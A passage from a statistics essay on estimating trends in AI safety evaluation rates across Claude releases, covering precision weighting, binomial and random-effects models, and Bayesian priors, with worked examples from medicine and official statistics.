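Two analysts can therefore run almost identical commands on the same rates and weights and get intervals that differ in width by a factor of 17. One would report a significant improvement, and the other would report no significant improvement (p = 0.73). Both would describe the method as "weighted least squares with inverse-variance weights", so anyone publishing a trend should also state whether the software rescaled the standard error.

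The scale of the weights matters only under the known-variance treatment. Multiplying every weight by 100 makes the known-variance standard error ten times smaller but does not change lm's output. This matters for the running data because the ± sign may mean one standard error instead of a 95% half-width. If it does, the known-variance result becomes −0.075 ± 0.092, an interval that includes zero, while the lm interval stays the same.

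The relative-weight interval from lm is not always safer, because the residuals from only four releases are a poor guide to the noise level. If sampling error were the only noise, the lm interval would be almost twice as wide on average as the known-variance interval and would discard much of the information in thousands of graded responses. It would also be narrower about 19% of the time, when the points happened to lie unusually close to a line. For the Claude data, the wide interval reflects the observed scatter, but lm keeps the same slope and dominant weight for Sonnet 5. Rescaling multiplies every variance by 60, as if a release with a larger sample also had smaller real differences from the trend.

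Relative weights work well when noise shrinks in proportion to sample size. Breheny's slides include a simulated example of 130 medical practices in Pennsylvania, each with between 11 and nearly 2,500 diabetic patients. The data give each practice's average cholesterol level and the percentage of its diabetic patients taking statins. An equal-weight fit finds no significant relationship (p = 0.27). Weighting by number of patients gives a slope of −0.19 with a standard error of 0.07, close to the true value of −0.2 used in the simulation. Because the data are simulated, the example doesn't show that real practices, or real AI models, differ only through sampling.

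### Trends in official statistics

Government statisticians face a similar problem when they track the percentage of people with some condition through surveys whose precision changes from year to year. The US National Center for Health Statistics, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, has guidelines for this work. Ingram, Malec and colleagues (2018), in *National Center for Health Statistics Guidelines for Analysis of Trends*, compare three ways of estimating a slope from survey data:

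- Fit the line to individual respondents, using survey weights so that they represent the whole population.
- Compute one percentage for each year and give every year equal weight.
- Compute one percentage for each year and weight it by the inverse of its sampling variance.

Where individual respondents' records are available, the guidelines recommend fitting those instead of annual percentages. A survey may return to the same districts each year, which correlates the errors across years, and a regression on annual percentages usually ignores this correlation. Using the records also gives the test many more degrees of freedom, because these are then based on the number of sampled districts, rather than typically on the number of years. In limited simulations, this difference mattered little once a series had 20 or more time points. Published safety series have far fewer, so the choice between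 multipliers of 1.96 and 4.30 has a large effect.

Precision weighting is standard for birth and death records, where analysts usually work from published rates. Ingram and colleagues illustrate it with US teenage birth rates from 1991 to 2015. They fit lines to the logarithm of the rate, so that the slope converts to a percentage change per year, and use software to look for years when the slope changed. For ages 15 to 17, the rate fell by 5.8% a year from 1994 to 2003, was roughly stable until 2008, and then fell by 10.4% a year.

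The National Cancer Institute developed the Joinpoint software for cancer statistics. It tests slopes using a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the number of time points. For a single straight line, the degrees of freedom are the number of time points minus two. Since version 4.9, Joinpoint has also accepted correlations between years. The CDC uses Joinpoint's weighted least squares method for some trends in *Health, United States*, and EPA (2022) uses weighted linear regression for rates of emergency room visits and hospitalizations for respiratory disease.

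Even with official data, the choice of software can change the conclusion. *Comparing Results Between Survey Analysis Software and the National Cancer Institute* (Rammon, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) supplements the guidelines because analysts kept getting conflicting results. In the most common conflict, Joinpoint found a change in trend that was no longer statistically significant when analysts refitted the same model to the individual survey records.

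Readers should check the guidelines' formula for precision weighting before using it, because as printed it appears to measure time from the ordinary mean year instead of the weighted mean. With unequal weights, the coefficients then no longer sum to zero, so the height of the line affects the estimated slope. For the Claude releases, that version gives a slope of −0.151, twice the correct value.

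Ingram and colleagues also warn in the guidelines that the slope from precision weighting "may have a questionable interpretation" because it changes when the sampling variance changes. If a survey agency enlarged its sample in one year, the estimated trend would change even if every annual percentage stayed the same. They add that the three methods may give similar answers if the sampling variance is constant over time or inversely proportional to population size.

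Neither condition holds for the Claude releases, whose sample sizes depend on whether users can switch thinking off. Suppose Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 only with thinking on, as it did the other two, and had measured the same rates from half as many responses. The half-widths for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 would have been about 0.13 and 0.10, and the precision-weighted slope would have been −0.029 ± 0.059. The apparent improvement would no longer be statistically significant, even though all four rates would be the same.

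## Modelling the counts directly

Precision weights are calculated from each release's measured rate because the true rate is unknown, so an error in the measured rate also affects the weight. Binomial regression avoids this problem by fitting a model to the numbers of events and responses, so it does not need a separate variance estimate for each release.

### How a lucky result gains weight

Suppose two releases both have a true harmful-output rate of 1%, and testers grade 1,000 responses from each. By chance they find 5 harmful responses from one release and 15 from the other. The plain average is 10, which is correct. For rare events the variance of a count is nearly equal to its expected value, so an analyst who relies on the measured rates gives the two counts weights of 1/5 and 1/15. The weighted average is

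(5 × 1/5 + 15 × 1/15) / (1/5 + 1/15) = 7.5

The release that happened to get the lower count has three times the weight of the other. This doesn't average out over repeated tests, because the lower count always gets the larger weight.

Physicists, who often fit curves to particle counts, call this the Neyman bias. Csanád, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of χ² Variants for Poisson-Distributed Data and Ratios*, measured it by spreading 40 million random entries over 400,000 bins, an average of 100 per bin, and fitting a single constant to the counts. Weights based on the observed counts gave 98.99. Taking the variances from the fitted value instead gave 100.50, because raising the fitted value also increases the variances that divide the squared residuals. Maximum likelihood gave exactly 100. The two errors stayed at about one count and half a count when the average rose to 200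 and 400, and adding bins doesn't shrink them.

One count hardly matters for a release with 500 harmful responses, but it is a tenth of the rate for a release with 10. It can also tilt the line in a long series, because it lowers the fitted rate by about 1/n at each release, which is 0.2 percentage points for a sample of 500 responses and 0.02 for a sample of 5,000. If a developer's samples grew over the years, the early part of its line would be lowered more than the late part, and the line would show a slight deterioration that never happened.

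Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine studies. Standard methods ignore any correlation between an estimate and its estimated variance, and Jackson and White (2018) list this among the methods' hidden assumptions in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* Lin (2018) ran simulations for *Bias caused by sampling error in meta-analysis with small sample sizes* and found bias in pooled odds ratios, risk ratios and risk differences, but none worth noting in pooled differences between means.

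### Weighting by sample size alone

The simplest fix is to weight each release by n alone, without the measured rate. This is nearly optimal if the true rates lie close to a gently sloping line, because p(1 − p) is then almost the same for every release. With the recovered sample sizes of the four Claude releases, the weights change as follows.

| Release | Harmful-output rate | Share of weight, published half-widths | Share of weight, n |
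| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.21% | 28.7% | 32.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.49% | 11.9% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80% | 47.5% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46% | 11.9% | 16.0% |

The slope is now −0.037 points per release, about half the −0.075 obtained using the published half-widths. If the sampling variance is calculated from a single overall rate of 1.15%, the slope's half-width is 0.046. Its interval runs from −0.083 to +0.009, so the improvement is no longer statistically significant.

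Luck explains very little of this change, because Sonnet 5's measured rate is unlikely to be off by much more than its half-width of 0.07 points. The published half-widths are defensible, since a low rate is measured more closely in percentage points than a high one. But the precision-weighted fit also assumes that every true rate lies on the line. If Sonnet 5's true rate were on the n-weighted line, at about 1.13%, its half-width would be 0.083 points rather than 0.07. The published half-width is right only if Sonnet 5 lies well below the line, and in that case the fit's assumption is wrong. Weights taken from measured rates pull the line towards a low release, whether the release is low by luck or its true rate is low.

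### When there are no events

The problem is easiest to see when a measured rate is zero. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports the following over-refusal rates on the API for harmless requests related to child safety.

| No. | Release | Over-refusal rate | Half-width, points | Responses | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.44% | 0.18 | about 5,200 | 23 |
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.00% | none given | 2,600 (assumed) | 0 |
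| 2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.63% | 0.22 | about 5,000 | 31 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.15% | 0.10 | about 5,750 | 9 |

The last two columns are calculated, and are approximate because of rounding. Fable 5's sample size can't be calculated because it has no half-width. The figure of 2,600 assumes about half as many responses as for the other models, because Fable 5 always uses thinking. Opus 5's result on claude.ai, also with thinking only, implies about 2,500. Fable 5's result there implies closer to 2,000, but that estimate is based on only two or three refusals.

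Taken literally, a measured rate of zero gives Fable 5 infinite weight and forces the line exactly through its point, as if testers had proved that the model never refuses such a request. Analysts usually either drop Fable 5 or apply a continuity correction, which adds half a refusal and half a non-refusal to its counts. Dropping it gives a precision-weighted slope of −0.106 ± 0.068 through the remaining three releases, an apparently significant improvement. Keeping it with the correction changes the sign of the slope, to +0.030 ± 0.051. Fable 5's rate is then 0.02%, and its half-width of 0.053 is the smallest of the four, so the release with the fewest responses gets 70% of the weight.

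Zero refusals still say something definite about the true rate. If that rate is p, the probability of no refusals in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves this probability at 5% or more satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 2,600 responses the upper limit is about 0.12%, so Fable 5's true rate could be close to Opus 5's measured 0.15%. The limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error at the top. Programs that allow only 2.5% at the top, as an ordinary 95% interval does, get about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. StatsDirect's *Proportion Meta-analysis*, a help page for a statistics program, gives the opposite case, an invented drug trial in which all 37 patients took their medication and the true proportion could be as low as 90.5%.

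### Binomial regression

A binomial model starts from the probability of the counts. If a release has true rate p, the probability of exactly y events in n responses is proportional to pʸ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ. Multiplying these probabilities across releases gives the likelihood, and its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

Σ[y ln p + (n − y) ln(1 − p)]

The fitted line maximises this sum. A release with no events contributes n ln(1 − p), which is finite and needs no correction. This term favours a low rate, more strongly when the sample is larger.

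The model also has to connect p to the release number. A straight line in p itself can fall below zero, so most analysts use the logistic form:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × release number

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of an event, and its logarithm, the log-odds, can take any value. The function that connects the rate to the line is called the link. With this link, the likelihood is largest where

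Σ(y − np) = 0 and Σx(y − np) = 0

The fitted event counts must add up to the same total as the observed counts, and the two totals must still match when each count is multiplied by its release number. Neither equation includes an estimated variance.

No formula solves them directly, so software repeats a weighted least squares fit. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* (2024), a tutorial for the Stata command metapreg, describes the logistic estimates as the limit of a sequence of such fits, with new weights in each round. One round goes like this:

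1. Compute p for every release from the current line.
2. Turn each measured rate into an approximate log-odds, by taking the line's value and adding (y/n − p)/(p(1 − p)).
3. Give each release the weight np(1 − p), the precision of that log-odds.
4. Fit a new line by weighted least squares, and stop once it hardly moves.

The variances are calculated from the fitted line, not from each release's own rate, so a lucky result no longer gets extra weight. They also stay fixed within each round of fitting, which avoids the opposite error of half a count. *Combined Neyman-Pearson Chi-square* (2019), a physics paper on the same biases, lists this kind of iteration among the known remedies.

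The effect is easiest to see in the running data with a straight line fitted to the rate itself. The precision-weighted slope is −0.075. Recomputing the variances from the fitted line and refitting changes the slope to −0.029, and further rounds bring it to −0.034, where it converges. The first round removes most of Sonnet 5's extra weight.

With the logistic link, the slope for the four Claude releases is −0.032 in log-odds (95% interval −0.073 to +0.008). Few readers can picture a log-odds, but the conversion is short. Raising e to the power −0.032 gives 0.968, so the odds of a harmful response fall by 3.2% with each release. When events are rare, the odds and the rate are almost the same, so the rate also falls by about 3.2% of itself. The fitted rates are 1.20%, 1.16%, 1.13% and 1.09%. To get percentage points, multiply the slope by p(1 − p):

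−0.032 × 0.0115 × 0.9885 = −0.00037, or −0.037 points per release

This slope and its half-width of 0.046 both match the results from weighting by n. However, the conversion from log-odds to points depends on the rate. At a rate of 50%, the same log-odds slope would be a fall of 0.8 points per release, so a published log-odds slope should come with the fitted rates.

Anthropic publishes percentages, so an outside reader has to fit such a model to counts recovered from the published figures. If the ± sign marks one standard error, the recovered counts are smaller, and the half-width of the slope's interval grows to 0.09 while the slope stays at −0.037.

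### The Cochran–Armitage test

An analyst who only wants to know whether a rate has risen or fallen can skip the repeated fitting. The Cochran–Armitage test, named for two statisticians who worked on it in the 1950s, starts from the assumption that all releases share one rate, p̄, the total number of events divided by the total number of responses. It compares each release's events with the number expected at that rate, and multiplies the difference by the release number:

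T = Σx(y − np̄)

If there is no trend, T averages zero and has variance p̄(1 − p̄)Σn(x − x̄)², where x̄ is the average release number, weighted by n. Dividing T by the square root of this variance gives z, and values of z beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

For the child-safety data, 63 refusals in 18,550 responses make p̄ 0.34%.

| Release | x | Refusals | Expected at 0.34% | Difference | x × difference |
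| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 23 | 17.7 | +5.3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 0 | 8.8 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 31 | 17.0 | +14.0 | +28.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 9 | 19.5 | −10.5 | −31.6 |

The last column adds up to −12.4. The variance is 89.1, so z = −12.4/9.44 = −1.3, and the two-sided p-value is 0.19. The trend is not significant. Fable 5's zero needs no special treatment in this test. The result changes little under different guesses about the counts. z is −1.4 with 2,000 responses for Fable 5, and −1.1 with 5,200 responses for each of the other three and refusals to match their published rates.

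Dividing T by Σn(x − x̄)² gives the slope weighted by n, here −0.047 ± 0.070 points per release. So the test is the same calculation as a linear fit weighted by sample size, with one shared rate in the variance. It is also equivalent to the first round of a logistic fit that starts from a flat line, and the full fit gives nearly the same z.

### The dispute over transformations

Medical researchers who combine proportions, such as the share of people infected in different surveys, have long debated how to handle rare events. For a long time, the standard approach was to transform each proportion and then weight it by its precision. *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* (Lin and Xu, 2020) explains why the most familiar transformation, to log-odds, doesn't solve the problem. For y events in a sample of n, the estimated variance is 1/y + 1/(n − y), which still depends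 on the observed events. Zeros again need a continuity correction, which can noticeably shift the combined result when events are rare.

The arcsine transformation gets around both difficulties. It replaces p with arcsin √p, whose derivative is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). Squaring that and multiplying by the binomial variance cancels the rate:

p(1 − p)/n × 1/(4p(1 − p)) = 1/(4n)

The weights then depend only on sample size, and a zero count causes no problems. Freeman and Tukey refined the transformation in 1950 by adding two arcsines, one computed from y/(n + 1) and the other from (y + 1)/(n + 1), which keeps the variance steadier at low counts. Their version became popular in medicine. *Cardiovascular Events After Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, a meta-analysis of a cancer treatment's side effects, uses it because proportions near zero may otherwise receive "inappropriately large weights".

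The Freeman–Tukey transformation depends on n, so converting a combined result back into a proportion requires a sample size, but a combination of several studies has no single sample size. Analysts usually used the harmonic mean, which the smallest studies dominate. Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis*, illustrated this problem using five surveys of hepatitis C in Nepal, whose sample sizes ranged from 29 to more than 200,000, with a harmonic mean of 85. The combined prevalence came out as exactly 0.00 per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.00, although the surveys had found infections. The plain arcsine transformation gave 1.94 per 1,000, and logistic regression gave 1.95.

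Defenders of the Freeman–Tukey transformation blame the use of the harmonic mean as the sample size. Abdulmajeed, Chivese and Doi (2025), in *Overcoming challenges in prevalence meta-analysis*, recommend using the inverse of the combined result's variance instead, which gives 1.91 per 1,000 for the same surveys. In their simulations with very small proportions, 94.5% of the Freeman–Tukey intervals contained the true value, compared with 86% of those based on log-odds.

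Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, had already argued that no choice of sample size for converting back can fix the method, because the problem arises in the transformation itself. Two of the Nepal surveys found 32 infections among 16,557 people (0.193%) and 1 among 676 (0.148%). The transformation reverses their order, making the second value larger than the first. When Röver and Friede combined the two and converted back with the inverse-variance sample size, the result was 0.194%, above both original rates.

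Abdulmajeed and colleagues reply that the effect of sample size on the transformed value is at most equivalent to changing the proportion by about half a percentage point. That is small for a disease whose prevalence varies from 1% to 20%, but not for AI safety rates such as the four harmful-output rates in the running data, which span only 0.7 points. The distortion depends on n, because at these low rates the transformation acts much like adding half an event to each count. This adds 0.5 points for a release with 100 responses but only 0.002 for one with 28,000, so the order is at risk of reversing only when some samples are small.

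The defence's simulations compare Freeman–Tukey only with the log-odds transformation, but the critics recommend replacing both with a model of the counts. Schwarzer and colleagues see no clear advantage in an approximate method now that common software fits binomial models, and Lin and Xu agree. In Jackson and White's example of 12 small trials of a treatment to help people stop smoking, the usual log-odds method, with halves added to one trial that had a zero count, gave an odds ratio for quitting of 1.92, and logistic regression gave 2.03. The difference is modest, and both intervals exclude 1.

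Lin and Xu warn that binomial models that also estimate how much true rates vary may not converge when there are fewer than about ten studies or events. A series of four releases is well below that. A logistic regression with only an intercept and a slope rarely has this problem unless nearly all the counts are zero.

### Scatter that the counts don't explain

A plain binomial model describes sampling error more accurately than precision weighting with known variances does. But both methods assume that sampling error is the only noise, so they leave out any real difference between a release and the trend line.

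This assumption fails badly in the child-safety data. Software for the Cochran–Armitage test often splits the total variation between groups into a part due to the trend and a remainder. In UCLA's worked Stata example, which uses ten years of random data, the total chi-square statistic of 5.05 splits into 0.03 for the trend and 5.02 for departure from it. A departure of 5.02 is unremarkable because with ten groups it should average about 8.

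For the four child-safety rates, the total is 27.8, of which the trend accounts for 1.7. If the true rates lay on a line, the remaining 26.1 would average about 2 and exceed 6 only 5% of the time. The models' refusal rates clearly differ, but a steady rise or fall does not describe the differences. The departure from a line is even larger in the running data, at about 119. The binomial half-widths of 0.070 and 0.046 do not account for this variance between releases, so they are too small for judging whether a company's releases tend to improve, however carefully the counts are modelled.

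## Allowing for differences between releases beyond sampling error

Real differences between the four Claude releases are to be expected because each had its own training. In the Opus 5 card, for example, Anthropic attributes that model's higher rate on the API mainly to responses about illegal substances and disordered eating, which occasionally gave more practical detail than they should have. The strongest argument against weighting by sampling error alone is that measuring such a quirk more precisely doesn't help predict whether the next model will share it.

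### Two sources of scatter

The remedy is to add a term to the line:

measured rate = a + b × release number + release deviation + sampling error

The release deviation is the distance between a release's true rate and the line. It averages zero, and its variance, written τ² (tau squared), is the between-release variance. Its square root τ is easier to picture because it is in percentage points. As before, the total variance of a measured rate is τ² plus its sampling variance v, so the best weight for each release is

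w = 1/(τ² + v)

The slope formulas are the same as in the precision-weighted fit. Medical statisticians call this model a random-effects meta-regression and apply it to studies instead of releases. *Using the bayesmeta R package for Bayesian random-effects meta-regression* (Röver and Friede, 2022) sets out the model with a normal distribution for each source of scatter.

The table shows what happens to the Claude data as τ grows. The half-widths treat τ as known.

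| τ, points | Weight of Sonnet 5 ÷ weight of Fable 5 | Sonnet 5's share of weight | Slope, points per release | Half-width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | 47.5% | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 35.6% | −0.030 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 29.2% | −0.007 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.2% | +0.002 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1.02 | 25.3% | +0.005 | 0.35 |
| very large | 1 | 25% | +0.006 | very large |

The top row is the precision-weighted fit and the bottom row has the slope of the equal-weight fit, so the two methods are the extremes of one model. It takes very little between-release variance to move from one to the other. At τ = 0.05, which is less than Fable 5's standard error of 0.07, more than half of the apparent improvement disappears.

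A release's weight can't exceed 1/τ², however large its sample. If τ² is 0.15, about what the Claude data suggest, a release with a rate of 1.24% needs about 7,300 responses to reach 90% of that limit. Releases with small samples still get less weight. If Anthropic had graded only 100 responses from Opus 5, Opus 5 would get about a tenth of Sonnet 5's weight. It would get the same weight as Sonnet 5 under equal weighting, and less than a thousandth of Sonnet 5's weight under precision weighting.

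### Testing for extra scatter

Cochran's Q tests whether sampling error alone could explain the residuals. It is the sum of squared residuals from the precision-weighted line, each divided by its sampling variance:

Q = Σ(y − a − bx)²/v

If the releases differed from the trend only by sampling error, Q would average the number of releases minus two, which is 2 for the four Claude releases. Instead, Q is 121, with Opus 4.8 contributing 0.3, Fable 5 28.3, Sonnet 5 43.3 and Opus 5 49.0. The probability of sampling error alone producing a value that large is about 1 in 10²⁶. Even if the ± sign marks one standard error, Q is 31 and the probability is about one in seven million. Statisticians call variation beyond what sampling error predicts overdispersion.

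A high Q is normal in some fields. In *Better than Random*, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2013) wrote that, of the hundreds of meta-analyses in economics, they knew of none in which sampling error alone could explain the spread of results.

A low Q is much harder to interpret, because Q grows with sample size. If Anthropic had measured the same four rates from a fiftieth as many responses, Q would have been 2.4, which is not significant, even though the releases would have differed just as much. An analyst who switches to random effects only after a significant Q will therefore tend to leave out τ² when samples are small.

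### The improvement disappears

The analyst has to estimate τ² from the same residuals. The Paule–Mandel method raises τ² until the weighted squared residuals sum to their expected value, here 2. For the Claude releases this happens at τ² = 0.150, so τ is 0.39 points. The DerSimonian–Laird method subtracts the expected value of Q from Q and divides the result by a constant calculated from the weights and release numbers. This gives τ² = (121 − 2)/658 = 0.181, so τ is 0.43 points.

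With either value the slope is +0.005 points per release. The improvement of 0.075 points, which looked statistically significant under precision weighting, has disappeared.

The simplest 95% interval multiplies the slope's standard error, 1/√S, by 1.96. That gives ±0.34 with the Paule–Mandel estimate and ±0.38 with the other. Both are too narrow because they treat an estimate of τ² from four points as if it were the true value. The Knapp–Hartung adjustment deals with this in two steps. It first checks the estimated variances against the residuals:

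q = Σw(y − a − bx)² / (number of releases − 2)

It then multiplies the standard error by √q and replaces 1.96 with the multiplier from the t distribution, which is 4.30 for four releases. With the Paule–Mandel estimate, q is 1 by construction, so only the t multiplier widens the interval, which becomes ±0.75. With the DerSimonian–Laird estimate, q is 0.83, which offsets the larger τ², and the interval is again ±0.75. After the adjustment, the choice of estimator therefore hardly affects the interval. The interval is also nearly the same as the usual one from the equal-weight fit, because the weights are now nearly equal.

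The adjustment can make the interval narrower, because q can be close to zero if the points happen to lie near a line. To prevent this, Knapp and Hartung suggested replacing q with 1 whenever it is smaller, and *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) still includes this version among the methods for few studies. This version would widen the DerSimonian–Laird interval to ±0.83.

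*Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) tested both versions on averages of 2 to 11 simulated studies, with 10,000 data sets for each combination of settings. The original adjustment worked very well when all the studies were the same size. When some were ten times as large as others, its intervals missed the true value more than 5% of the time, especially with few studies. The modified version kept the miss rate close to 5% or below, but its intervals were very wide when there were only two or three studies. A series of releases with one small sample resembles the simulations with unequal study sizes, so the modified version is the safer choice there. The simulations did not cover rare events, though, and many safety rates measure rare events.

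Both versions also assume that the deviations are normally distributed. In simulations of meta-regression, *Robust Confidence Intervals for Meta-Regression with Interaction Effects* (2022) found that Knapp–Hartung intervals did worse than those from robust standard errors when the deviations were not normal, particularly with few studies.

### How little a short series reveals about τ

Four releases leave two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. A 95% interval for τ contains every value for which the weighted squared residuals are neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. For the Claude data, the interval runs from 0.20 to 2.5 percentage points, although the rates average only 1.24%. If sampling error is negligible, the interval runs from about half to six times the estimate with four releases, and from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate with eight.

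The estimate can also be exactly zero when the true value isn't. Suppose τ is as large as the standard error of each rate, so that half the variance comes from real differences. Both methods above would then estimate τ² as zero about 39% of the time with four releases and 19% of the time with eight. When this happens, software reverts to precision weights without warning.

Röver and colleagues give a medical example with three studies of a genetic variant in children with arthritis. All three estimators they tried gave a τ² of zero, but the 95% interval for τ extended to 0.33, a value at which 90% of the variance would come from real differences between studies. The conclusion about the effect depended on the method, since the plain interval and the original Knapp–Hartung interval excluded zero effect, while the modified interval included it.

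The same thing happens in the column of Anthropic's table for the bare models on the API, where the harmful-output rates of the four releases are, in order, 2.54%, 3.06%, 3.35% and 3.66%. These rates lie almost on a line, with Q at 1.7 and τ² estimated at zero. The precision-weighted slope is +0.38 points per release, a deterioration, and it is significant even after the modified Knapp–Hartung adjustment, which gives a half-width of 0.14. But the 95% interval for τ runs from zero to about 0.5 points, so the close fit may be luck. The mix of product classes also limits what this slope can show, as it does on claude.ai.

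### Adding variance or multiplying it

Random-effects models add the same τ² to every release's sampling variance. The alternative is to multiply every sampling variance by the same factor, estimated from the residuals, as R's lm command does with precision weights. Stanley and Doucouliagos call this "unrestricted" weighted least squares, because meta-analysis programs normally fix the factor at 1. For counts, the equivalent is quasi-binomial regression, which fits an ordinary binomial model and then rescales its standard errors.

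For the Claude releases, the factor is the s² of about 60 from the precision-weighted fit. Rescaling changes only the intervals, not the slopes.

| Method | Slope, points per release | 95% half-width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision weights, sampling error only | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| Precision weights, rescaled | −0.075 | 0.80 |
| Quasi-binomial | −0.037 | 0.78 |
| Random effects, Knapp–Hartung | +0.005 | 0.75 |

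Under every method that allows for extra scatter, four releases are too few to settle the direction of the trend. The methods give different best estimates because they rest on different assumptions about the deviations. A factor of 60 implies that true rates typically scatter around the line by 0.28 points for Sonnet 5 but 0.55 for Fable 5, partly because Anthropic graded fewer responses from Fable 5.

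A beta-binomial model, which lets each release's true rate vary at random around the fitted one, avoids this. In that model the variance of a measured rate is

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between responses from the same release. As n grows, this approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead of zero, so the model behaves much like the additive one. A correlation of only 0.0012 would produce the scatter in the Claude data. It would inflate the sampling variance about 70 times for a release with 57,000 responses and 35 times for one with 28,000, where a quasi-binomial model applies one factor to both.

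Thompson and Sharp similarly objected in 1999 that multiplying each study's variance by a constant had little intuitive appeal. Stanley and Doucouliagos accept that the additive model may be closer to the truth, but reply that rescaling works at least as well in practice. They simulated sets of 20 or 80 regression results in which the extra variance was additive, as the random-effects model assumes. On average, random effects brought coverage (the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value) only 0.6 percentage points closer to 95% than rescaling did, or 1.4 points closer with the Knapp–Hartung adjustment. The two methods had about the same typical error, except at the highest level of extra variance, where rescaling was more accurate.

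That exception came from the simulation's design. An omitted variable pushed each result away from the truth and also increased its reported standard error, so the least reliable results did tend to have the largest standard errors. Rescaling had its biggest advantage when half the simulated results were published only if statistically significant. The mean squared error of random effects was then more than twice that of rescaling, because small studies need large effects to reach significance and random effects gives small studies more weight. The paper later appeared in a journal as *Neither fixed nor random* (2016).

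In *Unrestricted weighted least squares represent medical research better than random effects*, Stanley, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) also preferred rescaling after comparing, by standard measures, how well the methods fit real data from 67,308 medical meta-analyses. But small medical trials tend to differ from one another more than large ones do, as Röver and colleagues note, and publication bias is common. Either would favor a method that links real scatter to sample size. In the Claude data, sample size depends on whether users can turn thinking off, and nobody has suggested that this makes a model's true rate less predictable. The additive model and its slope of about zero are therefore easier to defend here.

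### A prior for τ

When the data contain so little information about τ, an analyst can add outside knowledge with a Bayesian model. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution for τ, and then updates it using the measured rates. A common choice is the half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, which makes small values most likely and large ones increasingly unlikely but still possible. The fit averages over all plausible values of τ instead of relying on one estimate, so it never treats τ as exactly zero just because the measured rates happen to fall close to the trend line.

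*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI testing. It is a software package and set of methods from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its statistical models are hierarchical, meaning that related groups of results share a distribution whose spread is estimated, usually with a half-normal prior on that spread. None of the paper's three worked examples covers a trend across releases.

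The first example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall performance from 1,257 responses to coding questions and 6,768 to reasoning questions. Claude solved about 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions. Pooling all the responses gives 78%, close to the reasoning result because most of the responses were to reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the coding and reasoning results, just as a large τ makes the weights of releases more equal.

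Luettgau and colleagues also emphasize that the hierarchical intervals are wider than conventional error bars, but they compare 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error. For the coding result, an ordinary 95% interval is wider than the hierarchical one, with a half-width of 2.8 points compared with about 2.5. So the main gain in this example is in the overall estimate rather than the error bars for each subject.

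In the second example, the hierarchical model found the same differences between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as ordinary t-tests, with GPT-4o ahead on one coding benchmark and one reading benchmark. The third example used 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Models tended to pass or fail a given task on every attempt, so the results varied far more between tasks than a binomial model predicts, and a beta-binomial model fitted better. This extra variation was not between releases. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

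The next table shows results for the four Claude releases under half-normal priors of different widths. The intervals are Bayesian, so the slope has a 95% probability of lying inside each one, given the model and the prior.

| Scale of prior, points | 95% of prior lies below | Median τ after seeing the data | 95% half-width of slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
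| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 1.96 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Every interval is centred within 0.01 points of zero, but the widest is three times as wide as the narrowest. The first row corresponds to a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which Luettgau and colleagues use for the spread between subjects in their first example. An analyst who used the same scale for releases would assume in advance that large deviations are very unlikely.

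*On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) warns that the exact form of the prior can be crucial when there are few studies, and that statisticians disagree on how to choose one. Even with six studies, the prior may still strongly influence the estimate. In a transplant example by Röver and Friede, the prior median of τ was 0.34 on the log-odds-ratio scale, and the posterior median after six studies was 0.30. For a developer's releases, the best source for a prior would be the scatter between releases in earlier series of the same test. Without such data, an analyst can at least show the results for several priors.

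### When the scatter has a pattern

Every method so far treats the deviations from the trend as random. They may instead have a pattern, in which case allowing for a larger variance hides a mistake in the model. Suppose eight releases have true rates of 2% for the first four and 1% for the last four, because the developer improved its training once. A straight line fitted to these rates has a slope of −0.19 ± 0.11 points per release, with deviations of about 0.28 points. The analyst reports a steady improvement with some scatter and predicts a rate of 0.64% for the ninth release, although nothing suggests that it will differ from 1%. The residuals show the error, since they climb steadily through the first four releases, drop sharply at the fifth and climb again.

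It is hard to confirm the patterns that readily appear in data from only four releases. These are the Q values for some alternatives to a straight line in the Claude data.

| Model | Q | Degrees of freedom |
| --- | --- | --- |
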